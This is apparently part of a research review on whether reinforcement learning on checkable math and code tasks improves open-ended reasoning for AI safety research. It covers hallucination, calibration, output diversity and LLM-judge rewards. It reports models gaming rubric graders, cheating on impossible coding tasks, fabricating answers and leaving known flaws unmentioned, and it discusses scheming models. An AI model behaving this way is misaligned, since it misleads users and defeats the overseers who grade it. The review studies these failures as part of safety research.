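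OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument about the tests that developers use to compare models. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, which is enough to beat a model that answers "I don't know" on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. OpenAI proposes penalizing confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty.

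### Questions that call for no definite answer

The incentive to guess comes from training on questions that have answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the habit spreads to questions that don't, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out an essential detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer or depend on personal views. A model "abstains" if it avoids a definite answer, for instance by asking for the dog's weight or pointing out the false premise.

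Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models their developers built them from. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where they often invented information missing from the question. Giving one of them more tokens to think with made it more accurate, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell.

This widely quoted figure is only indirect evidence about RLVR, because both models had learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning. A less prominent but more useful experiment in the same paper tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stages were SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, then RLVR on mathematics and checkable instructions. SFT and DPO made the model abstain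 more on most kinds of question, and RLVR then made it abstain less. Results for a larger version were consistent with this.

Kirichenko and colleagues had already made part of the comparison that the essay calls for. Their test included false premises and questions with no agreed answer, although the essay's author thought nobody had measured whether models treat unsettled questions as settled. The test covers only one training recipe, however, and they used a small language model to identify abstentions, which matched human labels on about 88% of a sample. On questions with missing context, abstention fell most sharply during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

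The models' private reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did, which suggests that the answers left out some problems the models had detected. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but that their answers don't reflect this. Kirichenko and colleagues found that standing instructions about when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without causing many needless refusals. They doubt that a prompt can fix a basic weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. Still, if a model has already detected that a philosophical question is confused, the user may only need to ask about such problems for the answer to mention them.

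### Made-up answers in newer models

The essay's main example of confident guessing is o3. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reports that o3 made up answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also answered more of them correctly, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall and said more research was needed to find out why.

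If these are shares of all the questions, o1 gave no definite answer to 37% and o3 to only 8%. Which model looks better then depends on the scoring rule. On accuracy alone, o3 leads 59 to 47, but if each wrong answer subtracts a point, o1 leads 31 to 26.

OpenAI trained both models with large-scale reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR. An earlier comparison with ordinary models suggests the opposite. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer factual questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

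A later reasoning model was far more willing to decline. OpenAI gives these results on the same SimpleQA test:

| Response | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No specific answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model gave up two points of accuracy and avoided about two-thirds of the errors.

Other recent models still guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining. According to Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record in spring 2026 by getting 57% of the questions right. But when it didn't know the answer, it made one up 86% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 would get 57 right and about 37 wrong, and decline six. In newer results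 from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and scored 46, which implies roughly 22% wrong.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test on law, medicine, research and programming in which reasoning before answering generally reduced made-up claims. More reasoning did not reliably reduce them further, because it led to longer answers with more claims that could be wrong. Reasoning models differ so much in how often they guess that RLVR can't be the only cause. Companies' other training choices must matter a great deal.

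### Rewarding accurate confidence

A change to the reward can repair some of the damage. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q* along with each answer, and used the reward

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty also used to train forecasters.

If the model with a 30% chance of being right claims 100% confidence, it gets 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which averages −0.4. If it states 30%, it gets 0.51 or −0.09, which averages 0.09. A model that honestly states its probability *p* of being right gets *p*² on average, so it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

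The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the examples, they had removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer. They tested each copy on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
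|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL with the confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary RLVR model's accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 100% in both settings, as they would if its stated confidence were near 100% on almost every answer. Its calibration improved on the trained task only because its accuracy rose toward its confidence. On the other tests, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse.

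Training with the confidence reward improved calibration more than prompting did. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the trained task only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the confidence reward cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

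This is a good reply to the claim that RL must make models overconfident, but it covers only questions with an answer key. Nobody can compute *y* for the claim that moral realism is true. The error of 0.21 on the other tests is also still large, and Damani and colleagues found that the model could be highly confident in several contradictory answers. Finally, a number can't express every kind of doubt. If a user asks which moral theory is correct, a model that replies "utilitarianism, 40%" has admitted uncertainty but may not have considered whether the question has a single answer.

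### Fewer ideas or fewer phrasings

The essay's author is moderately confident that training narrows a model's output, but cautions that the usual measurements count words and phrases. A model's wording could become less varied without it losing any ideas, or more varied even as it loses some.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the two separately. They used Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released copies from three training routes. Think trains the model to reason at length, Instruct trains it to answer directly, and RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers drew 16 answers, discarded any private reasoning, and measured how far apart the final answers were in meaning. The table shows how much each stage changed that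 distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On these figures, RLVR caused little of the narrowing, and in the Think route it slightly reversed it. But the figures don't rule out RLVR as a cause, for two reasons. First, the Think model's SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million solutions by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it could have inherited a narrowness that RLVR had produced in these teachers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the small number of teachers, but their data can't separate the two explanations. Second, the RL-Zero models may have kept their variety because the training changed them so little. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics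 problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

RLVR did sharply reduce variety on some tasks. On those school problems, the Instruct route's RL stage removed 37% of the base model's variety. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for working code kept 88% of their variety on average, while the one rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also found fewer strategies per question after RL on mathematics, and base models can overtake RL-trained ones when given many attempts. Both findings suggest a real but modest loss of methods.

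Variety of wording and variety of meaning sometimes moved in opposite directions. In the Think model's stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An LLM judge still preferred these stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone who read only one of the 16 stories would see an improvement and miss how alike they all were.

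Distance in meaning is still an imperfect measure of how much ideas differ. An essay for pausing AI development and an essay against it may cover the same topics in similar terms and so count as close together. The researchers therefore also used a classifier that detects contradictions. On prompts about contested values, the Think model lost 78% of its variety in meaning, yet its answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. The researchers couldn't tell whether it was presenting several points of view or just being inconsistent. Contradictions no longer outnumbered agreements among the Instruct model's answers, which suggests that it had settled on one position.

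Some of the lost variety is harmless, because the base model's answers differed partly by being wrong in different ways. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by measuring variety again among only the correct answers, on tasks where answers could be checked. Less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one programming test, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions. They couldn't make the same correction for questions about contested values, which have no answer key, although those are the questions where it would matter most for philosophy.

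The essay suggests that training may suppress ideas rather than delete them, and that users can recover variety by drawing many answers or asking for several at once. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) tested various ways of prompting models for stories, including asking for several at once. With every method, instruction-tuned models wrote stories with substantially less varied content than base models did, and larger models mostly did worse than smaller ones. Turning off the Olmo Think model's reasoning didn't restore its variety. These methods may work better for arguments than for stories, but nobody seems to have measured how many distinct arguments they recover.

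### Prose that hides imprecision

The claim about prose has the least support, since it rests on the author's experience with recent models. The author finds that a model told to drop its compressed, jargon-heavy style soon returns to it. The author considers this harm less serious than the other two because a formulaic essay can still contain sound reasoning.

Imprecise prose can do more damage in conceptual work than elsewhere. Suppose a model writes that a safety plan "ensures robust oversight at every stage of deployment". The sentence doesn't specify who oversees what, or what would count as a failure, so a reader has to decide what it means before objecting to it. By contrast, a vague comment in a computer program does no harm if the program passes its tests.

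Existing measurements provide little evidence about whether this training makes writing less clear. Karouzos and colleagues found that the RL stage in the Think route made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks. This fits the complaint about formulaic style, but uniform prose can still be clear. An LLM judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's in about half of comparisons, so by that measure RL on its own neither improved nor worsened them. LMCA's clarity rating is closer to the essay's concern. Experts could use it to rate answers from different checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint produced each answer.

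### Comparing the checkpoints

The essay recommends that companies save a copy of each model before and after every major kind of training, then test the copies on open-ended work. Researchers could start with open model families and forecasting questions that have already resolved. For philosophy, trained people would grade the reasoning instead of the verdict, and would look at a model's best attempt out of many. They would check whether the model noticed a trap in the question, weighed alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty. One suggested trap question is "why did Gödel prove that arithmetic is inconsistent?", which falsely assumes that he proved this.

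This experiment could be unfair to an early copy, which might lose just because it had not learned to answer properly. Giving every copy the same brief training in how to answer would reduce this problem, although that training could narrow the model's ideas. Companies also mix the kinds of training together, so even an early copy may already have been influenced by RLVR. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 separate the stages more cleanly, but their small models may reason too poorly about philosophy for any difference to show.

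If the copy from just before RLVR gave better answers than the copy from just after it, the hypothesis would be right for that model, and a separate branch for conceptual work would be worth building. If the later copy gave better answers, RLVR on checkable problems would have helped with philosophy, and the benefit would have outweighed any loss of variety.

A mixed result seems more likely. The earlier copy might produce the best single idea in 100 attempts, while the later one did better on a typical attempt and was better at finding faults. The essay covers this possibility and suggests using different models to generate ideas and to attack them. This would help only if the second model could pick out the good ideas, which is much harder in philosophy than in mathematics. If the earlier copy's advantage disappeared once users told the later one to question the premise and offer several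 answers, RLVR would have changed the model's habits more than its abilities. Better instructions would then be a much simpler remedy than a separate model.

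## Does rewarding open-ended reasoning directly work better than relying on transfer?

For everyday requests, directly rewarding open-ended answers works better than training a model on mathematics and relying on transfer. Whether this holds for arguments about AI risk is much less clear, because a person or program has to judge each argument, and the model being trained can learn to please the judge instead of arguing well.

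To reward open-ended reasoning directly, researchers have given a language model a checklist to grade with, trained a language model to be a better judge, and scored answers by how closely they resemble a reference answer. Only some of these experiments include a model trained with RLVR alone for comparison, so the others don't show how much the direct reward adds.

### Checklists for an LLM judge

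A rubric lists what a good answer to one question should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, in a separate run, about 20,000 science questions. A stronger model wrote a rubric for each question, using its reference answer, and labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a "pitfall", meaning a mistake to avoid. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. Qwen then wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them against the rubric, and GRPO updated Qwen to favor the higher-scoring answers.

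The simplest way to turn the grades into a reward is a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If the only criterion is that the final answer is correct, this is ordinary RLVR.

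One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the problem too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. An answer that recommended all 780 could still get credit for the formula, the worked steps and its use of the patient's data. Those are worth 2.4 of the 5.3 points, so the dangerous answer would get a reward of 0.45.

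Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge read the rubric and gave the whole answer one score from 1 to 10. This lets the judge mark an answer down heavily for one fatal mistake, but it also makes the score depend more on the judge's opinion.

The table shows how models did on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, after training on 3,500 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
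|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Questions about AI risk have no such reference answers, but the result for human-written rubrics suggests that experts could make up for much of this lack by writing rubrics.

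A model may have more trouble writing useful pitfall criteria for a rubric. Removing these criteria did not change the score, and the researchers suspect that models are bad at anticipating which mistakes matter. In the argument about Aunt Dahlia, a useful pitfall would be "confuses reporting a belief with endorsing it". Claude Opus 4 made that mistake itself, so it might not have included it in a rubric.

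The study doesn't show whether training with rubrics works better than relying on transfer, because it didn't include a model trained with RLVR alone. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers both during training and in the main HealthBench comparison, where rubrics beat plain ratings by up to 31% in relative terms. Some of that gain may come from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. That can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, but that gain was only 7%.

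Models learn to exploit rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which models added long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. The earlier researchers proposed adding criteria that penalize such tricks. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), models also learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers falls.

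### A judge trained for the job

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents RLLM, a method in which a language model acts as a judge, reasoning about each answer before scoring it. To train the judge, the researchers collected answers to mathematics problems from Qwen3-1.7B, the small model they wanted to improve, and had a larger model label each answer right or wrong. They then trained Qwen3-32B on about 19,000 of these examples, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label. Finally, they used this judge to train the small model on 3,000 new problems.

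Some of the problems were "hard to verify", meaning they had a right answer that a simple program couldn't reliably recognize. For example, a program rejected "−4in" because the answer key had "−4ni". The table gives the small model's average score on five mathematics competitions.

| Training problems | Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35.2 |
| Easy to verify | Program with answer key (RLVR) | 39.6 |
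| Easy to verify | Trained judge with answer key | 40.9 |
| Hard to verify | Program with answer key (RLVR) | 35.7 |
| Hard to verify | Trained judge with answer key | 43.2 |
| Hard to verify | Trained judge without answer key | 43.4 |

The judge beat RLVR by nearly 8 points on the hard-to-verify problems but by little more than a point on the easy-to-verify ones, so its main advantage was making better training problems usable. It also worked without an answer key, which looks promising for philosophy, but it had learned from thousands of labels on problems that had right answers. Nobody can produce such labels for whether a plan to control a hostile model would work.

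The results also depended heavily on the judge. When the small model judged its own answers, its average rose only to 38.8, and training it as a judge first didn't help. The 32-billion-parameter judge was useful only partly because of its size. It raised the average to 41.9 without special training, and slightly less after training on answers from other models. Training helped only when it used answers from the model the judge would grade.

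Both findings are a problem for a company training its best model, because the company has no stronger model to use as a judge and would need new labels as the model changed.

Training with a judge that is usually right can still make a model worse. In another experiment in the same paper, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on problems with complicated mathematical answers. One small verifier agreed with people on 83% of a set of disputed cases, yet training with it lowered the model's average score from 13.3 to 9.5. Training with a stronger verifier raised the score to 31.8. This is discouraging because expert judges of philosophical arguments would struggle to agree with each other on 83% of disputed cases.

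RLLM also improved the small model's chat performance. Training on 1,000 real requests, with the model comparing pairs of its own answers, raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.5 to 43.9, while training with the best ordinary reward model raised it to 43.0. The researchers didn't compare either method with RLVR on mathematics, so the chat results don't show whether direct rewards work better than transfer.

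The paper doesn't report how models might game this judge, but *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists general weaknesses of LLM judges, including biases toward long answers, flattery and answers that assert their own quality.

### Rewards built from a reference answer

Jiang and colleagues, whose mathematics-trained model improved at chat but less than a directly trained one, tried to avoid LLM judges during training altogether. GPT-4o-mini wrote reference answers to ordinary requests and picked out their key points, with a few keywords for each. It also wrote short programs to check style, such as length and formatting. The reward averages the style score with a content score, which for each key point is

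$$\frac{\text{length of the longest shared sequence of keywords}}{\text{number of keywords in the longer list}}$$

One list contains the keywords in the reference answer and the other contains those in the model's answer, both in order and with repetitions. If the reference uses two keywords and the model uses the same two in the same order, the model's answer scores 2/2, or 1. If the model repeats the pair five times, its list has ten entries and its answer scores only 2/10, which discourages padding. When the team instead counted how many keywords appeared at all, the model wrote extremely long answers to include as many as possible, and its average score on five open-ended tests fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

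The team trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Base on 10,000 examples of each kind and on a mixture, which allows a direct comparison with RLVR.

| Training data | Average, six mathematics tests | Average, five open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| Mathematics, RLVR | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| Open-ended, reference-based reward | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half of each | 51.9 | 30.7 |

Rewarding open-ended reasoning directly led to scores 8.5 points higher on the open-ended tests than relying on transfer. The mixture caused almost no loss in performance, which agrees with the mixed mathematics and chat runs at Riverside. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, also cites work in which combining checkable rewards with rubrics did better than using either alone. A company can therefore combine direct rewards with training on mathematics and code.

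However, keywords are a poor guide to the quality of an argument. Suppose a reference answer warns that five safeguards all rely on one "monitoring system", so a "single failure" would defeat them all. Another answer could claim that the monitoring system is so reliable that a single failure is not a concern. It would get full marks for that point because it contains both keywords in the right order, even though it asserts the opposite. The method also rewards similarity to the reference answer, so a model could lose reward for finding a better argument.

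### OpenAI's experiment on beneficial traits

The broadest results from rewarding open-ended answers are OpenAI's, which concern how models behave. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared two models with the same starting point and amount of computing power. One had OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning data. For the other, the team replaced 5% of that mix with invented conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about risks, and came with its own criteria for a good response.

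The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the team had not built for this purpose, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In one example, a user whose only evidence was neighborhood videos and activists' statements asked for an encyclopedia paragraph describing a hospital explosion as a confirmed airstrike. The ordinary model complied and made up details of the crater. The trained model reported the airstrike as an allegation.

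Even when the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test of whether models cheat when given impossible programming tasks, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40 (higher means less cheating).

Rewarding the traits seems to have caused the improvement. The team also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness, and it did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. The model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven of them.

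The trained model also refused more often, in 23.9% of responses on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2%. But among cases where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. On evaluations drawn from real use, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points. The model's scores in science and software engineering also rose, so the 5% didn't seem to reduce its ability.

This is encouraging evidence that open-ended rewards can transfer widely, but the evaluations measured conduct such as honesty, not the quality of philosophical or strategic argument, which may respond differently to training. A model can usually already report an allegation as an allegation, so the reward only has to make it do so consistently. If a model can't identify why a safety plan would fail, however, it needs a new ability, or at least one that is much harder to bring out.

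Better conduct by models could still improve safety research. In Ryan Greenblatt's example, a model didn't mention a flaw in its dataset but recognized it as soon as he asked. Rewarding models for reporting problems without being asked might fix that, even if it doesn't make them better at philosophy.

### What a reward for safety questions could use

Expert ratings of arguments are the most direct source. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained a model to grade arguments from LMCA, whose subjects include AI safety, and found that training made its ratings of unseen arguments much more accurate. Neither that study nor any of the experiments above trained a model to write arguments about AI risk and tested it on new questions.

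The natural next step would be to use the improved judge as a reward. But the RLLM results suggest that a judge works best when trained on answers from the model it will grade, and LMCA's critiques come from people and older models, so experts would have to keep rating new arguments. LMCA also has only 1,461 critiques, compared with about 19,000 labeled examples for the RLLM judge.

Consistency between answers is much cheaper to check, since a program can compare a model's probabilities. As a reward, though, it is easy to satisfy without thinking. A model that gave every claim a probability of 50% would even satisfy the rule

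$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

because 50 + 50 − 50 is 50. Asking about three theories that can't be true together would expose it, since the probabilities would add up to 150%. But no set of such tests would expose a model that held a simple doctrine with complete confidence and applied it everywhere. Consistency is therefore more useful as a penalty added to another reward than as the main target.

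Reinforcement learning already works on forecasting questions, where the reward can depend on what happens instead of on a judge's opinion. The same outcomes could be used to reward arguments. Suppose a second model gives an event a 40% chance, then raises its forecast to 60% after reading an argument. If the event happens, the forecast's squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and the writer of the argument could earn the difference of 0.20. If the event doesn't happen, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.36 and the writer loses 0.20. Over many questions, persuasive but misleading arguments would lose reward. This method would still cover only questions that resolve soon enough to be useful, and an argument about whether a machine can deceive might never affect any forecast.

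### Learning the judge's opinions

The central objection to all rewards that rely on a judge is that the model will learn the judge's opinions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* writes the judge's score *J* for an answer *y* as

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

where the terms on the right are the answer's real quality, the judge's bias and random noise. Over many answers, the noise mostly averages out, but the bias always pushes in the same direction.

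Suppose one essay argues for pausing AI development, another argues equally well against it, and the judge scores the second very slightly higher. Standard GRPO magnifies tiny differences in score, so training could push the model toward opposing a pause as strongly as it pushes toward right answers in mathematics. If the company then used this model to judge its successor, the preference could become stronger with each generation.

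Researchers can detect a judge's bias in mathematics by comparing its verdicts with an answer key. They have no direct measure of quality in philosophy, so a model that has adopted its judge's opinions may seem to have become wiser.

One reply is to grade arguments instead of conclusions, as LMCA does. Researchers could also test a judge for bias before using it, by having it score equally strong essays on opposite sides of a question. Chiu and colleagues ran this test on MoReBench's criteria and found almost no difference in scores. A small gap on a fixed set of essays is reassuring, but a model in training writes millions of new answers, and training will reinforce those that benefit from any remaining bias. A judge's opinions also affect which considerations it treats as important. LMCA's experts disagreed widely about the critique on freedom and missing legs, even though they were grading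 the argument and not its conclusion.

Using several judges helps if their mistakes differ. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, reach the right verdict by majority vote about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. Language models learn from much of the same text, and sometimes from each other's answers, so their opinions on AI risk are unlikely to be independent.

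A second judge can also reveal when training has gone wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the model's answers to new prompts every 20 training steps, once with the judge that supplied the reward and once with a stronger judge from another model family. If the first judge's scores rise while the second's fall, the model is probably exploiting the first judge. A constant bias in either judge can't produce this pattern, because it moves all of that judge's scores by the same amount. But if both judges share a weakness that the model learns to exploit, both sets of scores will rise and the test will miss it. The researchers acknowledge that their stronger judge is not ground truth.

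The paper's remedy is to leave out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model never trains against quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Both make a rubric harder to exploit, but neither would correct a bias that affects the judge's scoring on every criterion.

Expert audits could catch errors that language models share. Experts could rate a random sample of the highest-scoring arguments without seeing the judge's scores, and the company could stop training if the experts' ratings diverged from those scores. This would be slow, since 200 arguments would take about 29 hours of discussion at the pace of LMCA's experts, but a large company could manage it because an audit needs only a sample. Experts also have opinions and blind spots. Auditors who mostly shared one view of AI risk might approve a model that had only learned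 to agree with them, so the company would need to choose experts who disagree with one another.

Relying on transfer doesn't avoid the objection, because companies also train their models on preferences. A model that learned reasoning only from mathematics would still get many of its opinions from whoever graded its chat answers. A company that rewarded arguments directly could at least choose judges for their skill at evaluating arguments and compare their ratings with those of experts.

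## How much does weak transfer matter for using AI in safety research?

Even if transfer is weak, AI could still do a lot of useful safety research, because much of that research consists of experiments that people can check. Weak transfer would matter most if AI systems became dangerous before they could help with the conceptual part of the research.

The worry rests on a short argument:

1. Making advanced AI safe requires conceptual work as well as experiments and engineering.
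2. AI improves fastest at work that people or programs can check.
3. So AI may speed up the development of dangerous capabilities before it can help much with the conceptual work.

The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true, because AI might improve fastest at checkable work and still become good enough at conceptual work in time. Whether it does depends partly on the size of transfer, how much conceptual work has to come first, and whether companies can train AI for that work directly.

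### How much safety work is conceptual

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research only has to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. What he calls "normal science" has fuzzier standards, but researchers can still use experiments and mathematics to find out when they are wrong. In conceptual research, neither helps much. Einstein's theory of relativity counts as normal science here, even though it was a huge conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions.

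Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, is normal science. For example, researchers have trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in other ways. Others have tested whether auditors can detect a hidden objective in a model. This work has an advantage over biology because researchers can inspect and alter a model directly and run experiments at computer speed. The conceptual part of alignment research includes defining agency, identifying new threats and judging an overall plan.

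Carlsmith accepts the first premise for superintelligent AI. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances, much as they could build an AI physicist without doing much physics. If he is right, people can leave most of the conceptual work until AI can do it.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, are less hopeful that the experimental part can go first. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they point out that an agent testing a new model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the responses. These decisions determine whether the experiment reveals anything about safety.

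A "fuzzy" task has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't specify how. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically flawed. One is deciding what experiments on today's models imply about a more advanced model that nobody can safely test in the situations that matter. Another is combining many results into one estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own.

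Errors in combining evidence can be large even if every result is sound. Imagine ten papers, each of which makes it twice as likely as before that a model is safe rather than scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would make the odds 1,024 to 1, so the chance of scheming would be about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then

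$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% \approx 5.1\%$$

or about 50 times higher. A reviewer could check each paper carefully and still miss this.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, thinks the philosophical part is even larger. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai argues that alignment may not be solvable in time without a long pause in AI development, and that some other risks probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without one. For example, treating AI systems well may require understanding consciousness, which philosophers have tried to do for centuries.

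Carlsmith agrees that such questions matter but doesn't think people have to answer them before building advanced AI. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he argues that people need to take the next few steps well but don't need to know the whole path. Societies already survive many philosophical mistakes. Experiments on transfer can't resolve this disagreement because it is about what safety requires.

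### Where AI improves fastest

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is a well-known statement of the second premise. Wei's "law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good solution is and a program can check many solutions within seconds. This fits well with METR's finding that agents do much better when progress is easy to verify.

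However, the law is about training on the task itself, so it doesn't rule out progress on other tasks. Scores for judging conceptual arguments have risen a lot since 2024. Models have also become good at writing, which no program can check. Bowkis and colleagues think this is a poor reason to expect transfer to harder judgments. People can usually recognize good writing, so companies can reward it directly. If direct feedback explains the progress in writing, that progress gives no reason to expect similar gains on tasks where the feedback is wrong.

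Carlsmith is optimistic partly because companies want AI that can design products, plan business strategies and find cures for cancer. Much of this work needs good judgment about which experiment to run or how to interpret a surprising result. Normal science therefore creates demand for the skills used in conceptual research, even though its results are eventually tested. If training on mathematics and code doesn't teach those skills, companies will have good reason to train for them in other ways.

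So far this demand has not always produced much direct work on philosophy. Dai complained in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* that more people were visibly working on AI's drawings of hands, which image generators used to get badly wrong, than on its philosophical reasoning. The gap has probably narrowed since then, because researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research now measure conceptual reasoning. But a company could satisfy most of its customers with a model that judges experiments well and moral theories badly.

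Carlsmith sees limits to the commercial argument too. A company that trusts bad advice about a training run loses time and money but can try again, whereas it may not get another chance if it trusts a flawed argument that its model is safe. Companies might also automate AI development first and turn to subjects such as biology only later, leaving less time to apply what they learned to safety.

### Whether help would come too late

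The third step of the argument is about order. A simple model shows why weak transfer alone doesn't settle it. Let *K* be an AI system's skill at checkable work, *t* the share of that skill that transfers, and *D* the conceptual skill it gets from everything else, including direct training. Its conceptual skill is then

$$C = tK + D$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI becomes useful for conceptual research when *C* reaches 40 and dangerous when *K* reaches 100.

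| Transfer (*t*) | Skill from other sources (*D*) | *K* when AI becomes useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 160 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 80 |

If reinforcement learning on math and code greatly improves reasoning about open-ended safety questions, AI will be able to help with safety research before it becomes dangerous. That help will come much too late if transfer is weak and nothing else improves this reasoning. But training directly on open-ended questions can compensate for weak transfer, so evidence that rewards for open-ended answers work would matter as much here as evidence of transfer.

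Carlsmith describes a scenario close to the second row, in which developers might keep training AI on tasks with clear metrics until its general ability carries over well enough to tasks without them. That could work, but it might require much more powerful systems, which would be more likely to scheme. Weak transfer would then both delay AI's help with conceptual research and make that help more dangerous to obtain.

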